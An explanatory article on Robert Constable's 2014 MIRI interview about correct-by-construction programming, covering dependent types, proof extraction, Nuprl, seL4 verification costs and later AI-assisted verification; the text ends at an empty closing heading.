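# Robert Constable's 2014 MIRI interview on correct-by-construction programming and trustworthy AI

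## What was the interview, and why did MIRI ask a proof-assistant researcher about AI?

On 2 March 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence, published an interview with the Cornell computer scientist Robert Constable. *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming* describes a way of writing software in which each program comes with a mathematical proof that it does its job. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Constable what the method is, whether it could apply to AI, and how its tools would develop over the next 10 to 20 years.

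Constable, born in 1942, studied at Princeton, where he worked with Alonzo Church, one of the pioneers of computer science. He earned his doctorate at Wisconsin in 1968 under the logician Stephen Kleene and joined the Cornell faculty the same year. He has supervised more than forty doctoral students at Cornell and was the founding dean of its Faculty of Computing and Information Science. Most of his research concerns the link between programs and proofs. In certain logics, a proof that a task can be done contains a method for doing it that a computer can run. In *Automated Reasoning*, his talk on receiving the field's Herbrand Award in 2014, Constable said that "constructive formal theories are programming languages."

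His group's main tool is Nuprl, a proof assistant that dates from 1984. People write proofs in a proof assistant, which gives some automatic help and checks every step. Before anyone can prove that a program is correct, someone has to write a formal specification, which states, in a precise mathematical language, what the program must do.

Benjamin Pierce, a University of Pennsylvania researcher whom Muehlhauser also interviewed, gave a good everyday example in MIRI's *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*. Pierce had helped write Unison, a program that keeps copies of files on two machines in sync. The team began with a precise, much simplified specification: when a run ends, every part of the two file systems is either up to date with the other copy or unchanged since the start. The team had to write a good deal of extra code to meet this condition at every moment, because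 a run can end at any time if a user kills the program or the network drops.

The next step is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its formal specification. A proof covers every input the specification allows for, while testing covers only the inputs engineers tried. Chip makers adopted the technique after a division bug cost Intel $500 million. In ordinary verification, engineers write the program first and prove it correct later, but Constable's approach is to produce the program and the proof together.

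### Three questions, and some that Muehlhauser did not ask

Muehlhauser began by citing a 2008 paper by Constable and his colleague Mark Bickford and asking what "correct-by-construction" and "secure-by-construction" methods are and why people use them. Constable answered in terms of types, the labels a programming language uses to record what kind of data a piece of code takes in and gives back. If a type is rich enough to specify a whole task (his example is factoring a number into primes), any program of that type is correct. If the type also specifies security properties, the program is secure as long as the assumptions about its surroundings, such as the layout of the network, hold.

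The second question was about the prospects for applying these methods to AI. Constable replied that proof assistants are themselves a kind of AI and that his colleagues were already using one, Coq, to check new rules for Nuprl, so in that sense the answer was "a clear yes". For machine learning, he said that people judge an algorithm by how well it performs, and that he would probably check its output rather than try to prove things about the algorithm. He also expected machine learning to make proof assistants much more effective by guiding them to proofs, which they would then check.

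When asked for forecasts, Constable said he was confident about the next five to seven years, had "ideas and hopes" about ten years out, and held "beliefs" about the long term. He expected more verified software in critical places, but no major industrial effort for a decade because of the cost. He also expected proof assistants to spread through university courses and eventually reach high schools. In the long term, he speculated, some evolved form of proof assistants might come to be "seen by nature as part of us".

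Muehlhauser did not ask about superintelligence, human values or existential risk, and Constable did not bring them up, so the interview is no evidence of what Constable thought about the dangers of advanced AI.

Muehlhauser did ask directly about "long-term AI safety" in another MIRI interview with the same date, *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*. He asked Tacchella, a Genoa engineer, whether researchers should build up from existing methods or start by imagining systems several decades away and work back. Tacchella admitted to an engineer's bias towards the first approach.

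The format also limits the Constable interview. His answers are long, with sub-headings and literature references, and read like written replies. Muehlhauser never follows up. The lack of follow-up matters most on the second question, where Constable spends most of his answer on automated reasoning. MIRI worried more about systems that learn, and one more question might have led Constable to say more about them.

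### Why MIRI cared about proofs

At the time, MIRI wanted to start a research field on the technical problem of getting good outcomes from future AI with very general abilities, including the ability to improve itself. According to its review of 2014, MIRI began that year with one full-time technical researcher and raised about $1.24 million over the twelve months. Muehlhauser had been exploring topics close to type theory since the previous summer, though it was not an obvious subject for such a group.

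In August 2013, in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, he described what he took to be a common view among people who study reliable AI. Testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and engineers have more ways to check it if they can also see how it works. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, which reveal very little about why it gives a certain result. A logic-based system stores its knowledge as statements with exact meanings, and engineers can apply formal verification to some such systems. But the opaque methods tend to be more capable, and were already far more widely used.

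Muehlhauser drew from this a tentative policy of putting disproportionate money and effort into transparent methods and into making opaque ones easier to read. But he also quoted Bowen and Hinchey's 1995 observation that even a showcase project for formal methods had applied them to only about a tenth of its system. And he wondered whether logic would keep its advantage at scale, since a system of 100,000 logical rules might not be easier to understand than a network of 100,000 linked probabilities, which one can at least query about what it "believes".

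Muehlhauser later put a version of that question to Gerwin Klein, who had led the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In MIRI's interview with him, Klein answered that what Muehlhauser called transparency mostly corresponds to complexity, and that engineers manage complexity by hiding detail. His example was the London Underground map, which is easier to use because it leaves out the bends in the track. That answer is reasonable for software that people design piece by piece, but less helpful for a neural network, which nobody designed that way.

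In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (October 2013), Muehlhauser argued that no proof makes a system certain to be safe, since the specification may leave out something that matters and the proof itself may contain a mistake. As an example of a mistaken proof, he cited a digital signature scheme that a group of cryptographers published in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later, another group showed that the scheme was easy to break, because the proof had an error that nobody had noticed.

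A proof assistant directly addresses that sort of error because the software checks each step. It helps much less with the first gap, because a proof can be flawless even when the specification is wrong. Muehlhauser thought the first gap was wider for AI than for ordinary software, because saying what "friendly" behaviour means involves a lot of philosophy. Even so, he held that a highly capable AI system nobody had proved correct "definitely won't work".

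Part of the reason for that strong claim is self-improvement. Muehlhauser later added to the post a 2005 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI research fellow, about what proof is good for. Yudkowsky wrote that if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. This appealed to people thinking about an AI that rewrites its own code, because even a small chance of error in each rewrite compounds. If the AI rewrites its code 10,000 times, and each rewrite carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal mistake, the chance that every rewrite is sound is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Yudkowsky hoped that proof could remove the independent chances of failure, though only for an AI that could reason at least as well as a human mathematician.

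None of this requires verifying a whole AI, and Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to do so. In a footnote to the October 2013 post, he suggested that early general AIs might have layers, with only the top, controlling layer built to allow proofs. He developed the idea on 21 January 2014 in a conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, which MIRI published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser pictured an agent that uses whatever works for vision and for moving its parts, built around a fairly small, rigorously verified core that makes the decisions. His model was seL4, which can run unverified drivers on top of it. He thought that in a couple of decades the verified core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4. He acknowledged that this would still leave open which values to give an AI that is smarter than its makers. Steinhardt doubted that proofs of safety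 were clearly necessary, and thought writing the specifications was the harder job.

The same conversation has the best clue to why MIRI asked Constable. Muehlhauser said that program synthesis, the automatic production of programs from specifications, might be more useful than decision theory, which was a large part of MIRI's research. Steinhardt agreed. Less than six weeks later, MIRI published its interview with Constable. He divides proof assistants into those for verification and those for synthesis, and puts Nuprl in the synthesis group.

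### The interview series

Constable was one of many experts interviewed for MIRI. Muehlhauser began the interviews in the middle of 2013, and MIRI had published 16 by the end of that year. In February, MIRI (2014) gave several reasons for doing them, including testing its own assumptions, learning things relevant to its strategy, and building relationships with researchers who might one day contribute. Each interview also took only a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis post. MIRI planned four or more interviews a month for 2014.

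The subjects ranged widely. When Muehlhauser (2014) listed the latest batch in MIRI's March newsletter, Constable appeared alongside interviews on space colonization, voting theory and America's readiness for biological attack. But software assurance was a steady theme, and these are the main interviews on it, ending with MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014):

| Interviewee | Work | Published |
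|---|---|---|
| Greg Morrisett | Secure and reliable systems | Second half of 2013 |
| Emil Vassev | Specifying software that adapts itself, for space missions | Late January or early February 2014 |
| Gerwin Klein | The seL4 kernel | 11 February 2014 |
| André Platzer | Logic for computers that control physical machinery | Between Klein and Constable |
| Robert Constable | Nuprl and correct-by-construction programming | 2 March 2014 |
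| Armando Tacchella | Proving limits on what a small neural network can output | 2 March 2014 |
| Benjamin Pierce | Secure hardware and software designed from scratch | 11 May 2014 |
| Johann Schumann | Checking flight and air-traffic software at NASA | 24 May 2014 |

Muehlhauser repeatedly asked these interviewees whether a system can be made safe late in development or must be designed for safety from the start. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, he described two "cultures" of system safety. People in the first build something that works and try to make it safe near the end, while those in the second think strong guarantees are generally possible only if safety shapes the design from the start. Vassev leaned towards the second. Klein thought that verifying finished code was too late, and had heard someone call it "post-mortem verification". Pierce asked friends in his field,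 and most said that securing a complex system afterwards was basically impossible, though a few offered possible exceptions, such as the web server Apache. Muehlhauser did not ask Constable this question, but correct-by-construction programming is a clear example of the second culture.

This agreement should not count for much, because the people who agree verify software for a living. Muehlhauser told Vassev that most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to took the other view. Some of those who agree also have close academic ties, since Pierce and Morrisett both took their doctorates under Robert Harper, who took his under Constable. In its February review, MIRI acknowledged that its 2013 attempts to test its assumptions, including the Morrisett interview, had either "weakly confirmed" some assumptions or made only small steps towards a good test.

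MIRI (2014) returned to the worry behind the question in an August post on the groundwork for AI safety engineering, writing that AI acting on its own in arbitrary domains "looks particularly difficult to verify". The post quoted a 2010 US Air Force report, according to which engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but lacked the verification methods to get most of them certified.

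By then MIRI had made interviews a lower priority. It decided to do so in mid-2014, citing "apparent diminishing returns", and turned more of its effort to recruiting researchers of its own. It still published 54 interviews that year, well above its target, but nearly all of them had begun in 2013 or early 2014.

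## How can a program be correct by construction?

Constable's method builds on the types that ordinary programming languages already have, such as "whole number" or "text". Before a program runs, a compiler checks that its types fit together. If a programmer passes text to a function that doubles numbers, the compiler rejects the program. In *Bug-free Code*, Lynn gives this confusion of numbers and text as a typical mistake that the check catches. The check is automatic but weak. The compiler accepts any function from whole numbers to whole numbers, whether it doubles its input, squares it or always returns 7.

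Correct-by-construction programming uses dependent types, which are types that can depend on particular values. *Innovations in Computational Type Theory using Nuprl*, a 2006 survey that Constable co-wrote with Allen, Bickford and others, introduces them with calendar dates. Suppose a date is any pair of a month from 1 to 12 and a day from 1 to 31. Then (2,31) has the right type, although 31 February does not exist. If the type of the day instead depends on the month, the days for month 2 can stop at 29. Then (2,31) fails the check, but (2,29) passes in every year because the type does not depend on the year.

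In MIRI's interview, Constable used the same idea to specify a whole task. The fundamental theorem of arithmetic is that every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. Constable turned the first half of the theorem into a type for a function called factor:

`(n:N++) -> (lst:List[Prime x Nat] where n = prod(lst))`

Here N++ is the type of whole numbers greater than 1, and Nat is the type of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The part after the arrow describes the output, a list of pairs. Each pair holds a prime and its exponent, and the product of the primes raised to their exponents must equal n. Constable's example is factor(24,750) = [(2,1),(3,2),(5,3),(11,1)], which is right because 2 × 9 × 125 × 11 = 24,750.

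To check this type, a proof assistant has to verify that the output multiplies to n for every n, and the programmer often has to help with the proof. Constable noted that OCaml, an established programming language, could not yet check it, but the proof assistants Coq (since renamed Rocq), Nuprl and Agda could. He thought first-year undergraduates could write the program "quite easily".

### Other lists that pass the check

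Constable's type is looser than the theorem. The list [(2,1),(3,1),(3,1),(5,3),(11,1)], with 3 entered twice, also multiplies to 24,750. So does the original list with (7,0) added, since 7 to the power 0 is 1. Any reordering also fits the type. All of these lists are correct, but two programs of this type can return different lists for the same number.

Ordinary mathematics is imprecise in the same way. Millersville University's *The Fundamental Theorem of Arithmetic* allows exponents of 0 and then calls the factorization unique except for order. This is literally false, because 36 is both 2² × 3² and 2² × 3² × 7⁰. Readers can work out the intended meaning, but a proof assistant works only with the literal statement.

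Constable handled uniqueness with a second function, which he suggested calling "normalize". It turns any factorization into a standard one, with the primes in order and each raised to the highest possible power. Uniqueness then means that any two factorizations of n normalize to the same list. Normalize must also drop pairs whose exponent is 0, a small step missing from his description. For example, the highest power of 7 that divides 24,750 is 7⁰, so the pair for 7 must be dropped.

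A programmer could instead put these conditions into the type of factor, by requiring the primes to increase and each exponent to be at least 1. Each n would then have exactly one valid list. Wiesnet (2025), in *Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory*, took a different approach and proved that any two prime factorizations of a number are rearrangements of each other. This required much preliminary work on rearrangements, which textbooks treat informally.

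Constable's type also puts no limit on running time. A program could try every possible list of primes and exponents until it found one that multiplied to n. It would have the right type but be too slow to be useful for all but small numbers.

### Proofs that contain a method

Nuprl, Coq and Agda all rest on constructive type theory, a logic in which a statement is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. Allen and colleagues set out what counts as a proof of each kind of statement:

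| Statement | What a proof consists of |
|---|---|
| A and B | A proof of A paired with a proof of B |
| A or B | A proof of one of them, with a tag for which one |
| If A, then B | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| There is an x with property B | A particular x, paired with a proof that it has the property |
| Every x has property B | A function that takes any x and returns a proof that it has the property |

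Under these rules, a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it. This excludes a law that most mathematicians use freely, "A or not A" for every statement A. A constructive proof of the law would be a method that takes any statement and either proves or refutes it. Such a method could decide whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. The law still holds in some cases, such as "n is prime or n is not prime", because a computer can test the possible divisors one by one.

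The stricter "or" also affects ordinary engineering. *EventML* (Rahli, Guaspari and colleagues, 2017) describes a language that works with Nuprl and is used to write programs that run across many machines. Suppose two identical copies of a process receive the same inputs. An output must have come from one copy or the other, but without labels nobody can tell which. A full constructive "or" would require that information. The EventML team therefore uses a weaker "or" that leaves it out, and no later step in a proof may rely on knowing which copy produced the output.

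### Extracting a factoring program

If a proof has to contain a method, software can pull the method out and run it, which is called program extraction. Constable and his colleague Joe Bates set out the idea in a 1985 paper, "Proofs as Programs", and Allen and colleagues describe how Nuprl does it. For each rule of inference, Nuprl's designers specified how to build evidence for the conclusion from evidence for the premises. When a proof is complete, Nuprl can combine these constructions into a program. A proof by cases becomes an "if", and a proof by induction becomes a function that calls itself.

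The factorization theorem has a short proof by induction. Take a number n greater than 1, and assume that every smaller number greater than 1 has a list. Try 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors, up to the square root of n. If none divides n, then n is prime and its list is [(n,1)]. Otherwise n is d × m, where d is the first divisor found and both d and m are smaller than n. By assumption d and m have lists, and joining them gives a list that multiplies to n.

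The program follows the proof line by line:

```
factor(n) =
  if nothing from 2 up to the square root of n divides n
  then [(n,1)]
  else let d = the smallest such divisor
       in factor(d) joined to factor(n/d)
```

Where the proof relies on the assumption about smaller numbers, the program calls itself on those numbers. It must stop eventually, because the numbers keep shrinking. On 24,750 it runs like this:

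| Number | Smallest divisor found | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| 24,750 | 2 | 12,375 |
| 12,375 | 3 | 4,125 |
| 4,125 | 3 | 1,375 |
| 1,375 | 5 | 275 |
| 275 | 5 | 55 |
| 55 | 5 | 11 |
| 11 | none, so 11 is prime | |

The result is [(2,1),(3,1),(3,1),(5,1),(5,1),(5,1),(11,1)]. It has the type Constable asked for but is not the list in his example. Normalize merges the two 3s and the three 5s and returns [(2,1),(3,2),(5,3),(11,1)].

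Wiesnet carried out nearly this extraction in Minlog, a proof assistant from Munich, and timed the resulting program on a laptop-class processor. It took 2.39 seconds to confirm that 10,000,019 is prime and 24.87 seconds for 120,000,007, a number twelve times as large. At that rate, each extra digit multiplies the time by roughly ten. Numbers with small factors were much easier. For example, the program split 3¹⁰⁰⁰ into its thousand factors within 28 seconds.

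One of Wiesnet's timings shows how closely an extracted program follows its proof. The program took almost twice as long to factor 100,160,063, which is 10,007 × 10,009, as it did to factor the larger prime 120,000,007. After finding 10,007, it starts looking for divisors of 10,009 from the bottom again, although it has already ruled out everything below 10,007. It repeats this work because the proof applies the same argument again to the smaller number.

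### One statement, slow and fast programs

The integer square root of n is the whole number r for which r² ≤ n < (r+1)². For 24,750 it is 157, since 157² is 24,649 and 158² is 24,964. The Nuprl group has used this example for decades. *Example from Elementary Number Theory*, a section of the group's 1986 book on Nuprl, proves that every non-negative integer has such a root. Nuprl then turns the proof into a function that returns the root paired with a proof that it is the root. A second small function keeps only the root.

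Not every proof directly yields a program. For contrast, Kreitz (2004), in *Constructive Proofs and Program Extraction*, showed the Nuprl seminar an indirect proof that every n has an integer square root. The proof starts by assuming that some n has none. But subtracting 1 from the smallest number whose square is greater than n gives an integer square root of n, which is a contradiction. Kreitz called the indirect route unnecessary because the proof already contains a constructive argument, since a computer can search for that smallest number.

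Kreitz, in *Derivation of a Fast Integer Square Root Algorithm*, gave three constructive proofs of the same statement and extracted a program from each:

- The first proof goes from n−1 to n. If r is the root of n−1, then the root of n is either r or r+1, and one comparison settles which. The program therefore works its way through every number below n, which takes 24,750 steps for 24,750.
- The second proof searches upwards from 0 until the next square would be too large. The program takes about as many steps as the root itself, so 157 here.
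- The third proof goes from n÷4, rounded down, to n. If r is the root of n÷4, then the root of n is either 2r or 2r+1. The program needs only eight divisions by 4 to bring 24,750 down to 0. On the way back up it builds the roots 1, 2, 4, 9, 19, 39, 78 and 157.

For a twenty-digit number, the first program would need at least ten billion billion steps and the third about 33. Yet the two proofs are almost the same, since Kreitz got the third from the first by swapping the induction rule and writing 2r in place of r at a few points. Either proof would do for a mathematician who only wanted to know that the root exists, but someone who plans to run the extracted program has to think about speed while writing the proof.

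### Extraction, type checking and verification

In the interview, Constable described coding his factor function with the right type and letting a type checker confirm it, rather than extracting the function from a proof. He said that correct-by-construction programming "sometimes includes" extraction. In extraction, a person writes a proof and gets the program from it, while in type checking, a person writes the program and supplies any proofs the checker needs to accept its type.

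Letouzey used both approaches in *Extraction in Coq* to define division on whole numbers. The specification requires a z such that z × y ≤ x < (z+1) × y, for any x and any y other than 0. In the first version, Letouzey built the function as a proof by induction, and found it very tedious to keep track of the algorithm inside the proof. In the second, he wrote the algorithm in one line: if y is at most x, subtract y from x, divide the result by y and add 1; otherwise return 0. Coq then required proofs that the number being divided shrinks at each step and that the answer meets the specification. Extraction produced the same OCaml program from both versions.

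The choice matters more on larger projects. A team in Nijmegen proved constructively that every non-constant polynomial has a root, so in principle the proof contains a method for computing roots. Letouzey reported that every attempt to compute approximate roots with the extracted program had failed. But extraction worked well for CompCert, a verified C compiler whose developers had written its functions directly as programs. This suggests that extraction works best when the person writing the proof already has a program in mind.

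Ordinary verification differs from both in that the program comes first. Marché's small example in *Integer square root* is an ordinary loop with a counter and a running sum. Marché annotated it with a condition on the input (x is at least 0), a condition on the result (the same inequality that Kreitz used) and facts that must hold on every pass through the loop, such as that the counter is never negative. The proof then has to show that the loop meets these conditions.

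This approach suits code with variables that change as it runs, the kind most programmers write. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the languages built into Nuprl and Coq are simple and based on functions, and that handling changing variables takes "a great deal of work". But someone who verifies finished code may find that its design makes the proof very hard, or that the code is wrong and needs rewriting.

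### Security and the assumptions behind a proof

Secure-by-construction programs are built the same way, but they usually run on networks, where much depends on the environment outside the program. Constable warned that the guarantee no longer holds if an assumption about that environment fails, for example because the network's topology (its pattern of connections) changes unexpectedly.

As part of the work on factorization, Wiesnet extracted a program from a proof. The program takes two lists of primes with the same product and matches each prime in one list with an equal prime in the other. Wiesnet then deliberately broke the equal-product assumption by giving it a list of ten 2s and a list of ten 3s. The program matched each 2 with the 3 in the same position and returned no error. This did not contradict the theorem, which applies only to lists with the same product.

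Rahli's *Interfacing with Proof Assistants for Domain Specific Programming Using EventML* works through a network example from Constable's group. Several machines form a ring and have to agree on a leader. Each has its own number and can send messages only to the next machine. A machine that is asked to start an election sends its number to the next one. A machine that receives a number passes on the larger of that number and its own. If a machine receives its own number, it declares itself leader.

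Suppose the machines in the ring have the numbers 3, 8 and 5, and the election starts at 3. Machine 3 sends 3, machine 8 replaces it with 8, and machines 5 and 3 pass the 8 along until it returns to machine 8, which becomes leader. Rahli used Nuprl to prove that in this protocol each round has at most one leader, and that if a machine in the ring receives a request for an election, some machine will eventually become leader. The first is a safety property, which in verification means that nothing bad ever happens (a different sense from "AI safety"). The second is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens.

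Both proofs depend on the machines having different numbers, and the liveness proof also depends on no machine failing and on messages arriving reliably. Rahli left the setting up and rearranging of rings out of the proof, so if someone mistakenly wired the machines into two separate rings in the same round, each ring could elect its own leader even though every machine was running the proved program correctly.

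An attacker could make machine 5 declare itself leader in this protocol by forging a single message that proposes 5 to it. Rahli and colleagues show how to write the assumption that nobody forges messages as an explicit condition, which requires that a machine following the protocol produced each arriving message earlier. A protocol guaranteed to withstand forgery has to work without that condition. Constable said his group had made an attack-tolerant version of Multi-Paxos, a protocol for keeping copies of a database in agreement.

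Constable thought the method "extremely effective" for the many problems whose assumptions are stable, and said it was very important to document those assumptions. Documentation helps only if someone also checks that the assumptions still hold once the program is running, because the proof will not reveal a change in the network.

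## How large was verified software, what did it cost, and were Constable's forecasts right?

Constable gave no figures on size or cost in the MIRI interview. He thought verification was becoming cost effective for certain key systems but would remain too expensive for industry to use widely. His own group and the team behind the seL4 kernel published records of their effort that can be used to check these judgments.

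### Multi-Paxos and ShadowDB

Constable's main example of recent work was his group's version of the database protocol Multi-Paxos. Suppose two machines each hold a copy of an account with a balance of 100, and the commands "add 10" and "set the balance to 50" arrive at about the same time. If the machines run the commands in different orders, one ends with 50 and the other with 60. Multi-Paxos makes the machines agree on the order, even if some of them crash. Its core, Paxos Synod, chooses the command for one place in the order at a time.

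Constable had already described this work in *Formally Generating Adaptive Security Protocols* (2013), Cornell University's final report on a five-year US Air Force project. He wrote that Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft all used Multi-Paxos, and that engineers were very reluctant to modify a working version because the protocol is so hard to implement correctly.

The Cornell group built its own version into a replicated database called ShadowDB. The protocols start out in EventML, and Rahli and colleagues describe the route from there to running code:

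1. A programmer writes the protocol in EventML, stating which messages a machine recognises and how it responds to them.
2. Software turns this into a Nuprl program and a logical formula that describes the same behaviour. Nuprl proves automatically that the program satisfies the formula.
3. Software also generates a simpler formula, which describes a machine's response to each event in terms of what the machine had computed earlier.
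4. People use these formulas to prove that the protocol has the property they want, for example that no two machines ever decide on different commands. They usually do this by tracing a message back to the inputs that caused it.
5. The group runs the program in Nuprl's own language or translates it into an ordinary one, such as Java or Lisp.

Schiper, Rahli and colleagues published the effort figures in *Developing Correctly Replicated Databases Using Formal Tools* (2014), three months after the interview. Paxos Synod took 2 days to specify and 3 weeks to prove. Nuprl proved 24 of the lemmas (intermediate results) automatically, and people proved the other 75 by hand.

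The three weeks came after years of building tools. The group had started with a simpler protocol in 2009. It first tried to get the core of Paxos by program extraction, but getting understandable code from the proofs was so hard that the group extended its logic and started from a more abstract description. By the end of the Air Force project, work that had taken two months in 2011 took two weeks.

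One failed proof attempt exposed a bug that the team's tests had missed. But another protocol could deadlock, leaving machines waiting for each other forever. The team missed this because it had proved only safety properties. Once a system deadlocks, it does nothing, so it can't violate a safety property.

The verified code was also slow, running at about a tenth of the speed of hand-coded Paxos. Its trusted base was large. The proofs are about Nuprl programs, so anyone who runs the Java version must trust the translator, the Java system, the operating system, the hardware and Nuprl itself. The proofs cover the agreement protocols but not the rest of the database.

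### What "attack-tolerant" meant

Schiper and colleagues assume that machines fail only by crashing, after which they stop sending messages. An attacker who controls a machine can instead make it send different false messages to different neighbours. Yet Constable told MIRI that the protocol was attack-tolerant.

His Air Force report explains the term. The group could generate 27 variants of a protocol, each with different code but proved to do the same job, and ShadowDB could switch between them while running. An attack tailored to one variant might fail against the next. In the group's tests, the system survived simulated attacks that made processes fail.

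There was also a theoretical reason to switch. The group showed that an attacker who controls the network and knows a constructive proof that the protocol never gets stuck can use that proof to stall it indefinitely, and the only defence is to change the protocol.

This defends against some attacks, but it is weaker than the word suggests. All 27 variants meet the same specification under the same assumptions, so switching between them does not help if a machine starts sending false messages and the proofs assumed that machines only crash. According to the Air Force report, one of the group's simpler protocols could "easily" be made to withstand arbitrary faults, but the group's 2017 EventML paper still had "Crash-Tolerant" in its title. Rahli, Vukotic and colleagues later addressed arbitrary faults directly in *Velisarios*, using Coq.

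### The price of seL4

The best data on effort from the period come from seL4, the verified kernel that Constable gave as an example of what was to come. The team's paper, *seL4*, reports 8,700 lines of C, 600 lines of assembly and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of C. The design and code took about 30 person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and libraries.

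The last stage of the proof, which linked the C code to a detailed design, found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and other kinds of analysis had found only 16 of them. Many of the 160 were simple mistakes, such as typos, but could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Published costs per line range from $230 to $700, mostly because the authors count different things. Three of the figures below come from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The other comes from *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team.

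| What the figure covers | Person-years | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| All verification work, including tools and abandoned models | 25 | About $700 |
| Design, code and proof, without one-off tools | Not given | Under $400 |
| Verification of the kernel only | 12 | Under $350 |
| The same team verifying a similar kernel again (an estimate) | 8 to 10 | About $230 |

The first and third rows both imply roughly $250,000 per person-year, so the gap between them comes from how much of the work each one counts. A company that already had the tools would pay the lower figures, while one starting from nothing, as the seL4 team did, would pay closer to $700.

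Klein compared this with a quoted $1,000 per line for evaluating software under a high grade of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. He admitted the comparison was not entirely fair, since certification covers more than verification. By contrast, *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, puts verification at about five times the cost of good ordinary engineering. The 2016 blog post gives a factor of only two to three, but it compares the cost with that of one similar kernel built at a university.

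These figures fit Constable's judgment well. Verification was already good value for the few buyers who would otherwise pay for top-grade certification, but it was not worth the cost for nearly everyone else.

Changing the code meant more proof work. When the seL4 team added a simple system call, the design and code took a day and the proof less than a person-week. But one optimisation that touched less than 5% of the code broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing it took about a person-year. Most companies change their software all the time, and few could accept the risk that a small change would take that much work.

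But Klein told Muehlhauser that a later proof about seL4 cost 20 times less than the original. The later proof established integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission. The team had already proved that the C code follows a much simpler abstract specification, so it only had to prove integrity for the specification, and the result carried over to the code. Later proofs are therefore cheap, but only after someone has paid for the expensive first one.

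### The industry forecast

Constable expected more striking examples of verified software within five years, but no major industrial effort "even for the next ten years". The first forecast came true quickly. By 2017, Klein and colleagues listed a verified crash-resistant file system, a verified concurrent kernel and a verified distributed system, and wrote that many such results had seemed infeasible five years earlier. The verified compiler CompCert was a commercial product, and seL4 was in use in space and in autonomous aircraft.

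The second part of Constable's forecast also held up. His ten years ended in March 2024, and in July 2026 *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* still described verified software as "the exception rather than the rule", which it attributed to the need to write proofs by hand. Constable's cautious forecast was more accurate than the seL4 team's prediction, in a 2016 blog post, that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within "a few years".

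The situation had changed by late 2026. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), a software-testing researcher argues that AI has made formal verification mainstream. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, lists three companies with new projects: Harmonic, which verifies software and hardware; SF-Tensor, which works on code for graphics chips; and &Truth, which plans to verify programs written by AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that Leo de Moura, creator of the Lean proof assistant, is a vice president at Amazon's cloud business. Much of this consists of announcements and plans, which are weak evidence of how much verified code companies run, while the evidence on cost is much stronger.

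### What happened when AI wrote the proofs

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use in labs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it with help from AI agents.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
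| Effort, including tools | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two authors |
| Proof writing | People | AI agents directed by the authors |
| Assumed to be correct | Compiler, assembly code, boot code, hardware | Proof checker, model of the hardware |

Even if both authors had worked on xv6 every day, they would have spent a little over half a person-year. At seL4's rate of $250,000 per person-year, their labour would cost about $21 per line, compared with $700 for seL4, including its tools. The AI subscriptions cost under $3,000, not counting rented cloud machines.

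The xv6 proof deals with several processors running at once, power failures and the compiled code, all of which the original seL4 proof left out. But it covers only safety properties, so it would not rule out a deadlock like the one in Cornell's protocol. It also does not show that one process cannot leak data to another, which the seL4 team later proved for its kernel.

xv6 was not designed to be verified. In 2014 Klein told Muehlhauser that a similar verification of such a kernel was unlikely at the time but that this could change in 5 to 10 years; it took about 12 years. The work still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. Coq checked the 1.6 million lines of proof, so the two researchers did not have to read them.

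*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a project that handed even more of the work to AI. One researcher guided agents that wrote a just-in-time compiler, which translates programs into machine code as they run, along with its tests and proofs. A coordinating agent directed 22 others. The first version took about ten working days, and the whole project took four weeks.

The largest effort so far is from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

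A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains how the team avoided writing so many specifications by hand. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted each test into a formal statement that the program does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, and Claude then proved the statement. In the process, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

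This property is much weaker than the one proved for seL4, because a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. But attackers care about this sort of property, and the team proved it for existing code that nobody had written with proofs in mind.

*SpecAgent* (2026) reports that writing and checking specifications for a program with AI took 28 minutes and cost $0.62 on average. The paper compares this with a real project, a parser for security certificates, which took people five months. The comparison favors the AI, since $0.62 is an average over test programs and the parser was a single piece of working software.

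### What is still expensive

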